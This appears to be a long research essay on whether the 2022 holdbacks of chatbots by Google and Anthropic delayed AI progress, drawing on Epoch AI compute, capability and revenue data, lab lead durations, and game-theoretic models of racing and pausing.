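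Both estimates concern whether OpenAI released ChatGPT at all, but judging the holdbacks requires knowing the effect of changing the release date. If GPT-4 would otherwise have drawn everyone's attention to AI, it would have done so on 14 March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT did. Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks is 7% to 27% of that interval, which implies that most of a delay in public release would not delay progress at the frontier. Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks is 54% to 108% of it. At the top of his range, delaying ChatGPT by a week would delay AGI by slightly more than a week, which is possible only if the late start also made the later race less intense.

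### What happened to money and computing power

AI investment did rise sharply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, two to five times Habryka's figure for all AI investment in 2023. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* finds that chips alone now cost tens of billions of dollars a quarter. The commenter who thought companies could not spend so much so quickly had assumed they would spend a third of it on salaries, but conceded that this share might be much too high. Companies put enormous sums into chips and buildings, which they can buy much faster than they can hire engineers.

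Chip sales are the best sign that something unusual happened around ChatGPT. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI links the surge to the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and to Nvidia's new H100 chip. Computing power per dollar hardly changed between 2023 and the middle of 2024, so most of the surge must have come from buyers spending more.

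This gives a rough upper limit on the effect. Suppose that without ChatGPT and GPT-4, new computing power had grown 2.5-fold in 2023, as it did later. It would then have ended the year 2.4 times lower than it actually did, and at that rate would have needed another eleven and a half months to catch up. On these assumptions, the two launches together brought forward the supply of computing power by almost a year, far more than either Christiano or Habryka expected.

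But that is the effect of people discovering what chatbots could do, and ChatGPT's release date determined only when they did. If they had found out three months later, the surge would have begun about three months later, not a year later. Some of it would have come even without ChatGPT, because Nvidia had designed the H100 before anyone outside OpenAI had used ChatGPT, and buyers would still have wanted a better chip. The comparison also assumes that 2023 would otherwise have looked like 2024 and 2025, which were years of great enthusiasm for AI. Without either launch, growth might have been slower than in those years.

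The computing power that labs used to train their best models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, following the same trend before and after ChatGPT, with no similar surge. Across a wider range of models, Epoch AI finds growth of 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because of increased spending. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025, or 2.5-fold a year.

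A steady trend is some evidence for Christiano, who said he tends to think fundamentals matter more, and chance less, than Habryka does. It isn't decisive, because steady exponential growth gets harder to fund. A lab that has spent $4 million on a model can raise the next $20 million fairly easily, but few investors would have paid for a $10 billion training run in 2022. The trend may have continued only because something like ChatGPT brought in the money in time, in which case it would look just as steady even though ChatGPT was essential to it.

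Chip sales surged in 2023, while frontier training grew steadily. Most AI computing power probably doesn't go to the frontier labs, according to Epoch AI, and the surge added capacity for running models as well as for training them. Much of the money that followed ChatGPT therefore went to serving customers and equipping companies some way behind the leaders. This is a reason to think Habryka's weight of three to five times is too high, though customers' payments do help fund later training.

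### Looking for a bend in late 2022

If ChatGPT sped up frontier progress, the change might show up in measurements of what the best models can do. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into a single score. It normally leaves out models from before 2023, because too few tests of them exist, but Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* extends it back to December 2021. The analysis takes the highest score reached by each date and compares how well the scores fit a single straight line and two lines that meet at a bend.

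Two lines fit the data better than one, and the best fit puts the bend at 8 April 2024, sixteen months after ChatGPT's launch. Progress was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 afterwards. When the researchers repeated the calculation on random resamples of the data, 90% of the bends fell between March 2023 and August 2024. The start of that range is more than three months after the launch.

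The individual scores are more informative than the fitted lines. GPT-3.5 scored 118.6 in March 2022, and no model beat it until GPT-4 scored 125.8 a year later. Both had finished training before ChatGPT was released. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus set the next record, 126.6, at the end of February 2024. So the best score available hardly rose in the first year of the ChatGPT boom. This is roughly what one would expect if money takes a year or more to produce better models, but it also means the index has no record close enough to November 2022 to show a bend there.

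Reasoning models, which labs train to work through a problem at length before answering, are a more obvious explanation for the later acceleration. OpenAI released the first one in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of a speed-up on three of four measures and attributes it to these models. The fourth measure, which allowed models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no speed-up. The three measures that showed a speed-up concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically, so progress elsewhere may not have accelerated as much.

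That explanation isn't perfect either. The evaluation group METR rates models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* puts the change of pace on this measure in February or March 2024, months before the first reasoning model, and notes that several non-reasoning models are already on the faster trend. RLHF doesn't fit, because OpenAI was using it on released models by 2022. Money from the ChatGPT boom would fit the timing fairly well. Chips that companies ordered early in 2023 could have gone into models released a year later, and labs with more computing power could run more of the experiments that led to reasoning models. But we can't tell from the scores whether the money caused the change or the labs simply had a good idea in 2024.

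A trend line could not settle this question, mainly because the disputed effect is too small to detect. At 8.3 points a year, Christiano's four weeks equal about 0.6 points on the index, and Habryka's sixteen weeks equal about 2.6. In a more recent version of the index, from Epoch AI, the 90% interval for GPT-4 is more than nine points wide, from 120.8 to 130.1.

A fixed delay also could not be detected by tests for a bend, even with perfect data, because those tests measure changes in the rate of progress. If every model after 2022 had come out six weeks late, progress would have continued at the same rate from a slightly later start. Nor can ChatGPT's effect be isolated, because GPT-4, the H100 and Google's change of policy all arrived within about half a year of it, and there is no comparison case in which just one of them was missing.

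*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the distance between scores on a capability index, like the distance between IQ scores, depends on modelling assumptions. A year in which scores rise by 15 points therefore does not necessarily contain twice the progress of a year in which they rise by 8. Developers also choose what to test partly in response to what models can do. The article suggests that the 2024 acceleration might come from how progress is measured, even though two different measures show it.

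Amodei's recollection is about as precise as the data. When he returned to the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026, he said that the underlying technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That margin is too wide to show whether a different launch date would have delayed progress by a few weeks.

### Whether GPT-4 would have had the same effect

The measurements can't settle the question, so much depends on what would have happened if OpenAI had waited to release ChatGPT. Christiano thought the public's ignorance of what models could do was unstable, and facts that have emerged since mostly support him. OpenAI was already planning to release GPT-4 with a chatbot, and DeepMind and Anthropic had chatbots of their own. With that many companies aware of what models could do, the public was unlikely to remain ignorant for another year.

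Habryka thought that the reaction of a few big companies mattered more, and that they could have reacted differently. Amodei said something similar in his 2023 interview, when Patel asked him how much Anthropic had contributed to the industry's growth. He answered that Anthropic had not caused the big acceleration of late 2022 and early 2023, and that Google's reaction "might be ten times more important than anything else".

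Amodei's claim is plausible, although he made it loosely and it suited him, since he had just been asked about his own company's contribution. He had spent years at OpenAI and knew the industry well. Google had more money than any startup, its own AI chips and hundreds of researchers who had helped invent the field. Its change of mind redirected the entire company, which could matter more than the one strong competitor that OpenAI's success could add.

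Google's reaction may not have depended on when ChatGPT came out. If OpenAI had instead released a chatbot with GPT-4 in March 2023, Google would have seen a better product that threatened its search business just as much, and would presumably have declared its emergency then. Microsoft was going to use the model in Bing either way. The race could have been avoided only if OpenAI's first popular chatbot had frightened Google less. That could have happened if the public had got used to slightly better chatbots over a couple of years, but a launch with GPT-4 would have been abrupt.

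Amodei accepted a weaker form of the argument that much of this would have happened anyway. When Patel asked whether Anthropic was drawing physicists and others into AI, he replied that a lot of such side effects would have occurred regardless and some would not, because "at the margin, you're bidding things up". This is close to Christiano's suggestion to ask how many dollars of investment moved forward in time, and how far. A physicist who joins an AI lab in January instead of April contributes three extra months of work, and a company that orders its chips three months early has them for three extra months. These gains are different from adding a physicist or a chip that the field would never have had.

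The race may also have affected how easily AI can be regulated. Habryka worried less about the lost weeks than about the number of companies involved, because he thought AI would be harder to regulate once Google and Microsoft were both committed to it. Another commenter expected regulation to become easier, since large companies often favour rules that they can afford and smaller rivals can't, and a sudden run of startling products might make the public demand rules. Either effect could make AGI arrive earlier or later by more than the few weeks they were arguing about.

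### How an overhang can cancel a delay

Christiano had another reason to expect little lasting delay. He argued that if people underestimate AI for longer, progress is slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once they realise their mistake. He thought this effect, known as an overhang, would cancel most of the benefit of slowing progress by avoiding RLHF. His argument was about a training method, but it applies in much the same way to a company that withholds a chatbot.

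Several resources for AI progress were still unused at the end of 2022. OpenAI had GPT-4 and could keep improving it until release. Google had trained PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, by April 2022 but had not released it. Investors and big technology companies had plenty of money that they were not yet spending on AI, and Nvidia's better chip was entering production. All of this would still have been available in March 2023. The combined launch that Altman feared would also have been a bigger shock, which would probably have led to more spending on AI.

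Suppose investors and companies react three months late but more strongly, so that the field makes thirteen months of ordinary progress in each of the following years. It would recover one month a year, and the delay would disappear after three years. AGI would arrive late only if it came within those three years. So the effect of ChatGPT's date depends on how far off AGI was, which neither Christiano nor Habryka explicitly included in his calculation.

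Not every delay can be made up in this way. Factories don't build chips without orders, so some of the computing power that companies ordered in early 2023 would not have existed by the same date if they had ordered later. The same applies to data centres and user feedback. Ideas would have been only partly delayed, because researchers already at the labs would have kept having them during a quiet winter, but the people whom ChatGPT attracted to the field would have started later.

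An overhang can also make the delay less useful to those who wanted it. Christiano expected most good safety research to be done on systems close to the dangerous ones, so extra months in 2022, when models were weak and few people were working on the problem, were worth less than months closer to the arrival of dangerous systems. He much preferred a world where training a transformative model cost $10 billion to one where it cost $1 billion, because spending in the cheaper world starts lower and has more room to jump. In a footnote added long afterwards, he wrote that bringing forward "a ChatGPT-style wakeup by a week" would do no major harm and might even be a benefit.

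These considerations favour a figure between the two estimates, probably nearer to Christiano's. The surge in chip sales suggests that ChatGPT and GPT-4 together had a far larger effect on spending than 2% to 5%, so he seems to have underestimated the effect of the wake-up. But GPT-4 was already finished, so the wake-up is unlikely to have been postponed for long, and an overhang would have made up part of any delay. If Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude kept the public waiting for 90 days, Christiano's proportions imply that it delayed AGI by between one and three and a half weeks, and Habryka's imply between seven and fourteen weeks. A month is a reasonable guess, though the evidence is also compatible with no delay.

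## Who gained the lead, and how long it lasted

Even if the holdbacks of 2022 delayed progress by only a few weeks, they could still have decided which company led. OpenAI launched first and became famous. Google and Anthropic's restraint largely gave it the lead in consumer use, but not in model quality.

A lab can lead in research by finding methods that others copy. It can also lead by having the best publicly available model, the most users or the most revenue. In the table below, the research column is a judgement rather than a measurement. The revenue column compares only OpenAI and Anthropic, because Google makes most of its money from advertising.

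| | Research | Best public model | Consumer use | Revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2022 | Google, with OpenAI close | OpenAI (GPT-3.5) | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Late 2023 | OpenAI | OpenAI (GPT-4) | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Late 2024 | OpenAI | OpenAI (o1) | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Late 2025 | No clear leader | OpenAI (GPT-5.2 Pro) | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Late 2026 | Divided by subject | Anthropic and OpenAI, nearly level | OpenAI, with Google close | Anthropic |

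### What going first was worth

OpenAI would probably have had the best model in 2023 whichever lab launched first, because it had already trained GPT-4. Google and Anthropic released nothing as good that year. The September 2026 version of Epoch AI's capabilities index scores GPT-4 at 126.2, the best Anthropic model of 2023 at 121.1, and the best Google model at 116.9, with margins of error several points wide. Earlier launches of Claude or LaMDA would only have made ChatGPT less of a surprise, without closing that gap.

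Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in January 2023, according to *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play* (Bove, 2023). That was about 24 times what OpenAI had expected to spend on computing and data in all of 2022. OpenAI was already raising money when ChatGPT launched, so the chatbot doesn't fully explain the investment, but its record growth probably strengthened OpenAI's bargaining position.

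OpenAI also led Anthropic in revenue. It had about $1 billion in revenue in October 2023, according to Asplund, in *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle*. Anthropic took in $41 million in all of 2023, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand*, which takes the figure from that filing.

OpenAI also got feedback from millions of users, which is harder to value. This data does not seem to have been decisive, because OpenAI's lead in models did not grow as ChatGPT did. Anthropic matched GPT-4 in less than a year with far fewer users.

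Name recognition has probably been OpenAI's most durable gain. ChatGPT reached a billion monthly users faster than any other app, according to Sensor Tower figures in TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). By late July 2026 it also had close to a billion weekly users. OpenAI had meant to reach that number by the end of 2025, according to *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026). Investors who spoke to Forlini still regard the consumer brand as one of OpenAI's main advantages over Anthropic. People kept using ChatGPT through months in which Claude or Gemini scored higher, so habit seems to matter more to them than small differences in quality.

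### How long the lead in models lasted

OpenAI had the highest-scoring public model on 1,020 of the 1,267 days (about 80%) between GPT-4's release on 14 March 2023 and 1 September 2026, when Epoch AI collected its data. Anthropic led for 208 days and Google for 39.

OpenAI's first lead was its longest, lasting 352 days until Claude 3 Opus came out in February 2024. Its later leads lasted between 72 and 216 days. Its rivals' leads lasted between 16 and 84 days, although the latest, which began with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, was still going when the data ended.

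These counts depend on some very small score differences. Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 by 0.3 points, far less than the uncertainty in either score. The counts also leave out models that labs had not released publicly. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview by April 2026, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro topped the public ranking, so Anthropic led for longer than the 208 days counted.

The time rivals took to match each OpenAI model is more useful for judging holdbacks. Each lag below runs from an OpenAI model's release to the release of the first Anthropic or Google model in Epoch AI's table that scored at least as high.

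| OpenAI model | Released | First Anthropic match | Months | First Google match | Months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus | 11.6 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Claude Opus 4 | 5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.4 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.3 | Gemini 3 Pro | 7.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 3.4 |
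| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.1 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | None by 1 September | – |

Individual entries are uncertain. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.03 points below GPT-5, and counting it as a match would reduce Anthropic's lag from six months to 3.6. Google's eight-month lag in the fifth row is the least reliable figure. In data that Epoch AI published in May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than GPT-5.2 Pro, which would reduce that lag to just over two months. Still, every lag after GPT-4's is well under a year, and since late 2024 the closest rival has usually been two to seven months behind.

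### Two recoveries

Winning back consumers was the easier job for Google because it could put its chatbot, Gemini, in front of everyone who owned an Android phone. Gemini had 750 million monthly users by February 2026, according to 赵, in *追平OpenAI！Gemini月活用户突破10亿，为谷歌史上增速最快产品*. It had 950 million in July and passed a billion by 11 August, a date that EconoTimes' *Google Says Its Gemini App Passed One Billion Monthly Users* (2026) confirms. ChatGPT grew from 900 million weekly users to a billion between February and July. Weekly and monthly counts aren't comparable, since someone who opens an app once a month appears only in the monthly count, and OpenAI declined to give a monthly figure. Most likely, ChatGPT is still larger and Gemini is growing faster.

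Google reached a billion monthly users about two months after ChatGPT did, having launched its chatbot about four months later. It is hard to call that delay ruinous. The clearest cost of waiting is the $2.7 billion Google paid to get Noam Shazeer back. But people still associate chatbots with the name ChatGPT rather than with anything of Google's, and user counts don't measure that advantage.

Anthropic took longer to recover and did so differently. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic arguably had the chance to "seize the ChatGPT moment", and that waiting had "real commercial consequences". According to the Reuters story in Inside Retail, the company then spent about three years catching up. Around late 2024, Amodei moved researchers onto reasoning models after seeing OpenAI's early success with them, so Anthropic was still following OpenAI's research two years after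 ChatGPT.

Reuters dates the reversal to late 2025, when Anthropic released a powerful update to Claude Code, its tool for programmers. Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025, and was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. OpenAI moved people and money into its own coding product, and its chief revenue officer wrote to staff demoralised by Anthropic's growth.

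At the end of 2025, OpenAI was still well ahead. Sacra estimates its annual revenue rate at $20 billion, while Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter works out to about $8 billion a year. Epoch AI found that, since first reaching $1 billion a year, Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold annually and OpenAI's 3.4-fold, and projected that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in mid-2026. Anthropic did so roughly on schedule, and by early September its annual rate was above $65 billion and OpenAI's was above $40 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026).

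Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon or Google, Anthropic records the full price, although part of it goes to the partner. OpenAI records what remains after it has paid Microsoft. If both used the same method, the gap would be smaller, but Anthropic would probably still be ahead. Anthropic's accounting alone could explain the whole gap only if partners received 38% of everything its customers pay, including customers who buy from it directly.

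Anthropic may not stay ahead for long. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company had revenue of $17 billion that quarter but returned to an operating loss. Its quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third. Meanwhile, OpenAI has cut its prices, and programmers have been moving to its models. They also did so in the spring, when heavy demand for Claude Opus 4.6 hurt its performance and led Anthropic to tighten usage limits.

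OpenAI's three-year lead was far too long to attribute to the holdback alone. Claude came out only three and a half months after ChatGPT, and OpenAI also had a better model, Microsoft's servers and a product that anybody could try for free. Launching earlier would have given Anthropic none of these. Anthropic eventually caught up by selling coding tools to businesses, where being second with a chatbot was not much of a handicap. Still, the holdback may well have lost Anthropic its chance at the mass market, as Amodei believes.

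### The near tie of November 2026

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it by 17 November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested both models that day on tasks from Epoch AI's own office. Neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, nor did four other models.

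A model can lead overall and still trail in one field. In the previous generation, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that it scored a record 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 in software engineering. The pattern appears to have continued. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology. It ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but found it poor at software engineering. It described Fable 5.2 as smart but expensive, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon as much improved but overrated.

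### The gap to models that anyone can download

Once an open-weight model reaches a given level of ability, no company can withhold that level from anyone with enough computing power. Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models were behind closed ones on every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the best open-weight model available that day and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the scores on many random resamples of the test results and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of them.

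The average lag was four months by a lenient test, which an open model can pass while probably still being worse. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's central score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. The six-month figure looks closer to the truth, because the average gap was 8 points and the best public models have been gaining about 14 points a year, which makes the gap equal to nearly seven months of progress.

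Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025, so the gap has not been shrinking. It may also be larger than it looks. Open-weight models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, perhaps because their developers tune them more to the public ones. Closed labs also sometimes have better unreleased models.

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses another index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, and a simpler rule: find the earliest date on which any closed model scored as high as the new open one. By this rule GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in June 2026. The same rule applied to Epoch AI's scores puts Kimi K3, which came out in July, about four and a half months behind. The lag also varies by task. On a test of spatial reasoning that used photographs of half-built furniture, it was about seven months, according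 to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

### What a short catch-up time buys, and what it costs

If only the leading lab holds back a release, the public waits no longer than that lab's lead over the next one. At the lags measured since late 2024, OpenAI could have delayed public access by six weeks to seven months.

GPT-4 was the exception. If OpenAI had withheld it in March 2023, the public might have waited almost a year for an equally capable model, and possibly longer, because Google and Anthropic would not have had its success to spur them on. Withholding GPT-4 could therefore have delayed public access more than any other decision in those years, but OpenAI released it after seven months of safety work. Google and Anthropic's much-discussed restraint involved weaker models, with a rival close behind.

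A short catch-up time also reduces what a lab loses by restraint. A lab that continues training while it withholds a model keeps most of its technical position, and its next release may put it in front. Anthropic's experience in 2026 fits this. Nine weeks after withholding Mythos Preview, it took the top place on Epoch AI's index with Fable 5. Its revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second. It might have earned even more by selling Mythos Preview to everyone, but withholding the model evidently did not do the company serious harm.

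The argument is weaker for customers, where leads have lasted longer. Labs have regained the lead in models within months, but Anthropic took about three and a half years after ChatGPT's release to pass OpenAI in revenue, and nobody has yet clearly taken the consumer lead from OpenAI. A lab that wants the mass market therefore risks more by waiting than one that sells to businesses, because businesses switch when a better tool appears.

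### Labs that never caught up

All of this evidence comes from labs that recovered. Epoch AI's table includes more than fifteen developers that released a model in 2023, among them Databricks, Salesforce, Stability AI and an institute in Abu Dhabi. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have ever had the top score. Meta has never had it despite a huge budget, though its largest Llama model came within about a point of the top score in July 2024.

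Most of these developers did not fall behind because of restraint, since many of them gave their models away. Character.AI's founders were early, but they still went back to Google. The survivors all had money and computing power. Google had its own chips and a search business to pay for them. Anthropic had experienced founders and investors willing to fund years of losses. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that by the end of June 2026 Anthropic held more cash than any company outside banking except Google and Berkshire Hathaway. It had also committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing.

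A lab with one year of funding left could not have counted on having three years to catch up. If such a lab held back a chatbot in 2022 and then ran out of money, it probably left no record, so the cases of Google and Anthropic make waiting look safer than it was.

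## Formal models of a leader that pauses alone

The historical record covers only a handful of companies. Economists and philosophers have studied the question by making assumptions about a race, then calculating what a leader gains by slowing down and how long it can do so without losing its lead. Most of their models concern countries racing towards AI far beyond human ability, where the danger is a catastrophe, so they need some adapting before they apply to the chatbots of 2022.

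### Trading safety for speed

Much of the later work builds on Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, and if the AI doesn't, the result is a disaster for everyone.

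Only the winner's precautions count. A careful team that loses to a careless one has protected nobody.

The model also includes enmity, which is how much a team minds losing to a rival whose AI works. At 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The teams then settle into a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

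When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up can win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2. That gives the runner-up a nearly 20% chance of success, which is better than losing, since losing is worth nothing to it. If the leader chooses 0.3, the runner-up would have to abandon all precautions to win, and would gain nothing. The leader therefore chooses 0.3, the highest safety level that gives the runner-up no reason to undercut it.

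The probabilities of disaster below follow from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas when the maximum capability is 2, which is twice what a team gains by dropping every precaution.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
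| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the more teams there are, the less likely it is that a weak one wins. With a maximum capability of 4 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

Knowledge of capabilities also increases the danger, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. The risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, even its own. When enmity and the importance of capability are both low, it can be safer for teams to know every team's capability than only their own, but ignorance is still safest. If a rumour about Claude did cause OpenAI's two-week rush to release ChatGPT, the rush would be a reaction to news of a close rival.

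The model doesn't include time. A team chooses how careful to be, and someone builds the AI regardless, so we can't use the model to estimate how many months a leader could wait.

### A follower six months behind

*Agreements Have a Clock*, by Texas A&M University economist Gan (2026), models the race in calendar time, with a leading country and a follower six months behind it. The model begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering. At full speed, the leader needs another 18 months to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Computing power doubles every six months regardless of what anyone decides.

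The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning knowledge that reaches it from the leader:

Follower's monthly progress = own research + 10.6% of the remaining gap.

At the start, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader halts, the gap narrows and there is less left to copy, so the follower slows down as it approaches. In a simplified version with constant research speed, the catch-up time is

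*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*,

where *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader halts. A follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch up if *u* is about 3.9. It closes roughly 69% of the gap in the first six months, and then needs another six for the remaining 31%.

This is why the leader in Gan's main scenario can pause alone for 12.0 months before the follower overtakes it, even though it leads by only six months. But the twelve months is an assumption, because Gan took both the six-month lag and the twelve-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the diffusion rate to reproduce them. The model explains how a six-month lead could allow a twelve-month pause, but it doesn't provide evidence that it would.

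The answer changes a lot if the follower does more of its own research. It is six months behind in every row here.

| Progress from diffusion at the start | Own research capacity, relative to the leader's | Catch-up time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 months |
| None | 0.71 | 6.0 months |
| None | 1.00 | 4.4 months |

A follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in less than six months because computing power has grown since the leader made the same progress. Rival American labs seem closer to the bottom of this table than to the top. They copy from each other, but each could also make progress alone.

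A leader that slows down can stay ahead longer than one that stops. It keeps its lead indefinitely if it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In the main scenario, this requires the leader to use about 0.86% of its computing power, compared with 50% at full speed. If the leader uses 0.5%, the follower can overtake it after about 20 months.

A leader that is overtaken can also still win. If the leader stops for 36 months while the follower keeps going, the follower passes it after 12 months, but the leader finishes first, in month 39.6. This happens because the follower has nobody to copy once it is in front, and advances at about 13% of the leader's full-speed pace. A lone pause could therefore put the follower ahead for two years or more without changing who wins. The result depends on the follower's own research being weak, so it offers little reassurance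 to a lab with a strong rival.

### What a second country's pause adds

In Gan's scenario, the probability of a catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. The table gives this probability under two assumptions: that the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from both, or that both carry on to the end.

| Policy | First to finish ends the danger | Both carry on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
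| Leader alone pauses 12 months, all computing power to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Leader alone pauses 12 months, with safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause 12 months, with safety research | 27% | – |
| Both pause 24 months, with safety research | 7% | 79% |

In Gan's model, pausing alone for a year is almost as good as pausing together for a year, provided that finishing first ends the danger. The main benefit of an agreement is then that the pause can last longer. But if the follower still finishes its own AI, the lone pause lowers the risk by only five points, because what the leader learned doesn't make the follower's AI safer. Gan stipulates that finishing first ends the danger, and this assumption matters more than almost any other in the paper.

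Most of the benefit comes from the safety research. A leader that spends the year serving customers instead leaves the risk at 71% and also loses its lead.

Even a mutual pause gets harder to maintain. Computing power keeps growing while both countries wait, so a follower that secretly resumed work would need 12 months to catch up if it did so at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it did so after one year and 5.7 months after two. The leader therefore has less time to notice and respond, and must monitor more closely. With the payoffs and costs that Gan chose, the agreement stops being worth its cost after 18.9 months. It lasts until at least month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much, and never starts if monitoring costs twice as much.

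### Early pauses and late ones

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines the timing of a pause. It uses the same scenario but replaces the follower with a 12-month limit on delay. The catastrophe risk at full speed is 75%.

Keeping a model of a given ability in use is dangerous every month, and training a stronger one is dangerous at each step up in ability. A pause adds months of use but doesn't remove any of the steps, because the lab must still take them later.

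In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start of the 18-month period lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.72 points, from 75% to about 70%, even if safety research achieves nothing. Computing power accumulates during the pause, so the lab goes faster when it resumes. It makes up 6.8 of the 12 months, and the period ends only 5.2 months later than it would have without a pause. The risk falls because the lab spends less time with the later, more dangerous models.

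A late pause is different because the lab's model is already dangerous and less work remains in which to make up lost time. The two effects balance for a pause that starts in month 12.8. If that pause lasts 12 months, it postpones the end by 9.6 months, so the lab recovers only 2.4 months. Starting later than month 12.8 raises the risk.

Effective safety research makes the early pause far more valuable. Using the research computing power for safety in the first year, then repeating the original development path, cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. The value of another month of waiting still turns negative between about months 15 and 17, depending on how much computing power goes to safety. Three quarters of the danger in the scenario falls in the last three months, so waiting until the danger is obvious is too late.

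The case against late delay is stronger when the model includes a rival. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a rule that slows the leader only when its monthly risk gets too high raises the overall probability of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because the follower catches up when both have very capable AI.

The benefit of catching up depends on each step being equally dangerous however fast the lab takes it. If rushing makes a step more dangerous, the overhang could cancel the gain or reverse it. The best start date for a pause also depends on the pace of the race. If the whole period takes 36 months, Gan finds that the best lone pause starts in month 14.8 and leaves a 49% risk.

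### Whether racing is the best reply

Gan gives the two countries the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, but both do better if neither races than if both do. This is the usual argument against unilateral restraint, since a lab or country that holds back gets the worst outcome if its rival races and gives up an advantage if its rival doesn't.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, set out when that description is right. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to succeed gets *A*, the other gets *B*, and both pay a cost *c* if either accelerates. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance *x* of finishing first, which is less than half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

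(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If first place is worth 10, second place is worth 2, and the cautious country's chance of coming first falls from 50% to 25%, then accelerating against a cautious rival gains 0.25 × 8 = 2. Each country accelerates if the shared harm is less than 2. If the harm is greater, neither wants to accelerate first, and the problem becomes one of trust. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about a race between states for superintelligence.

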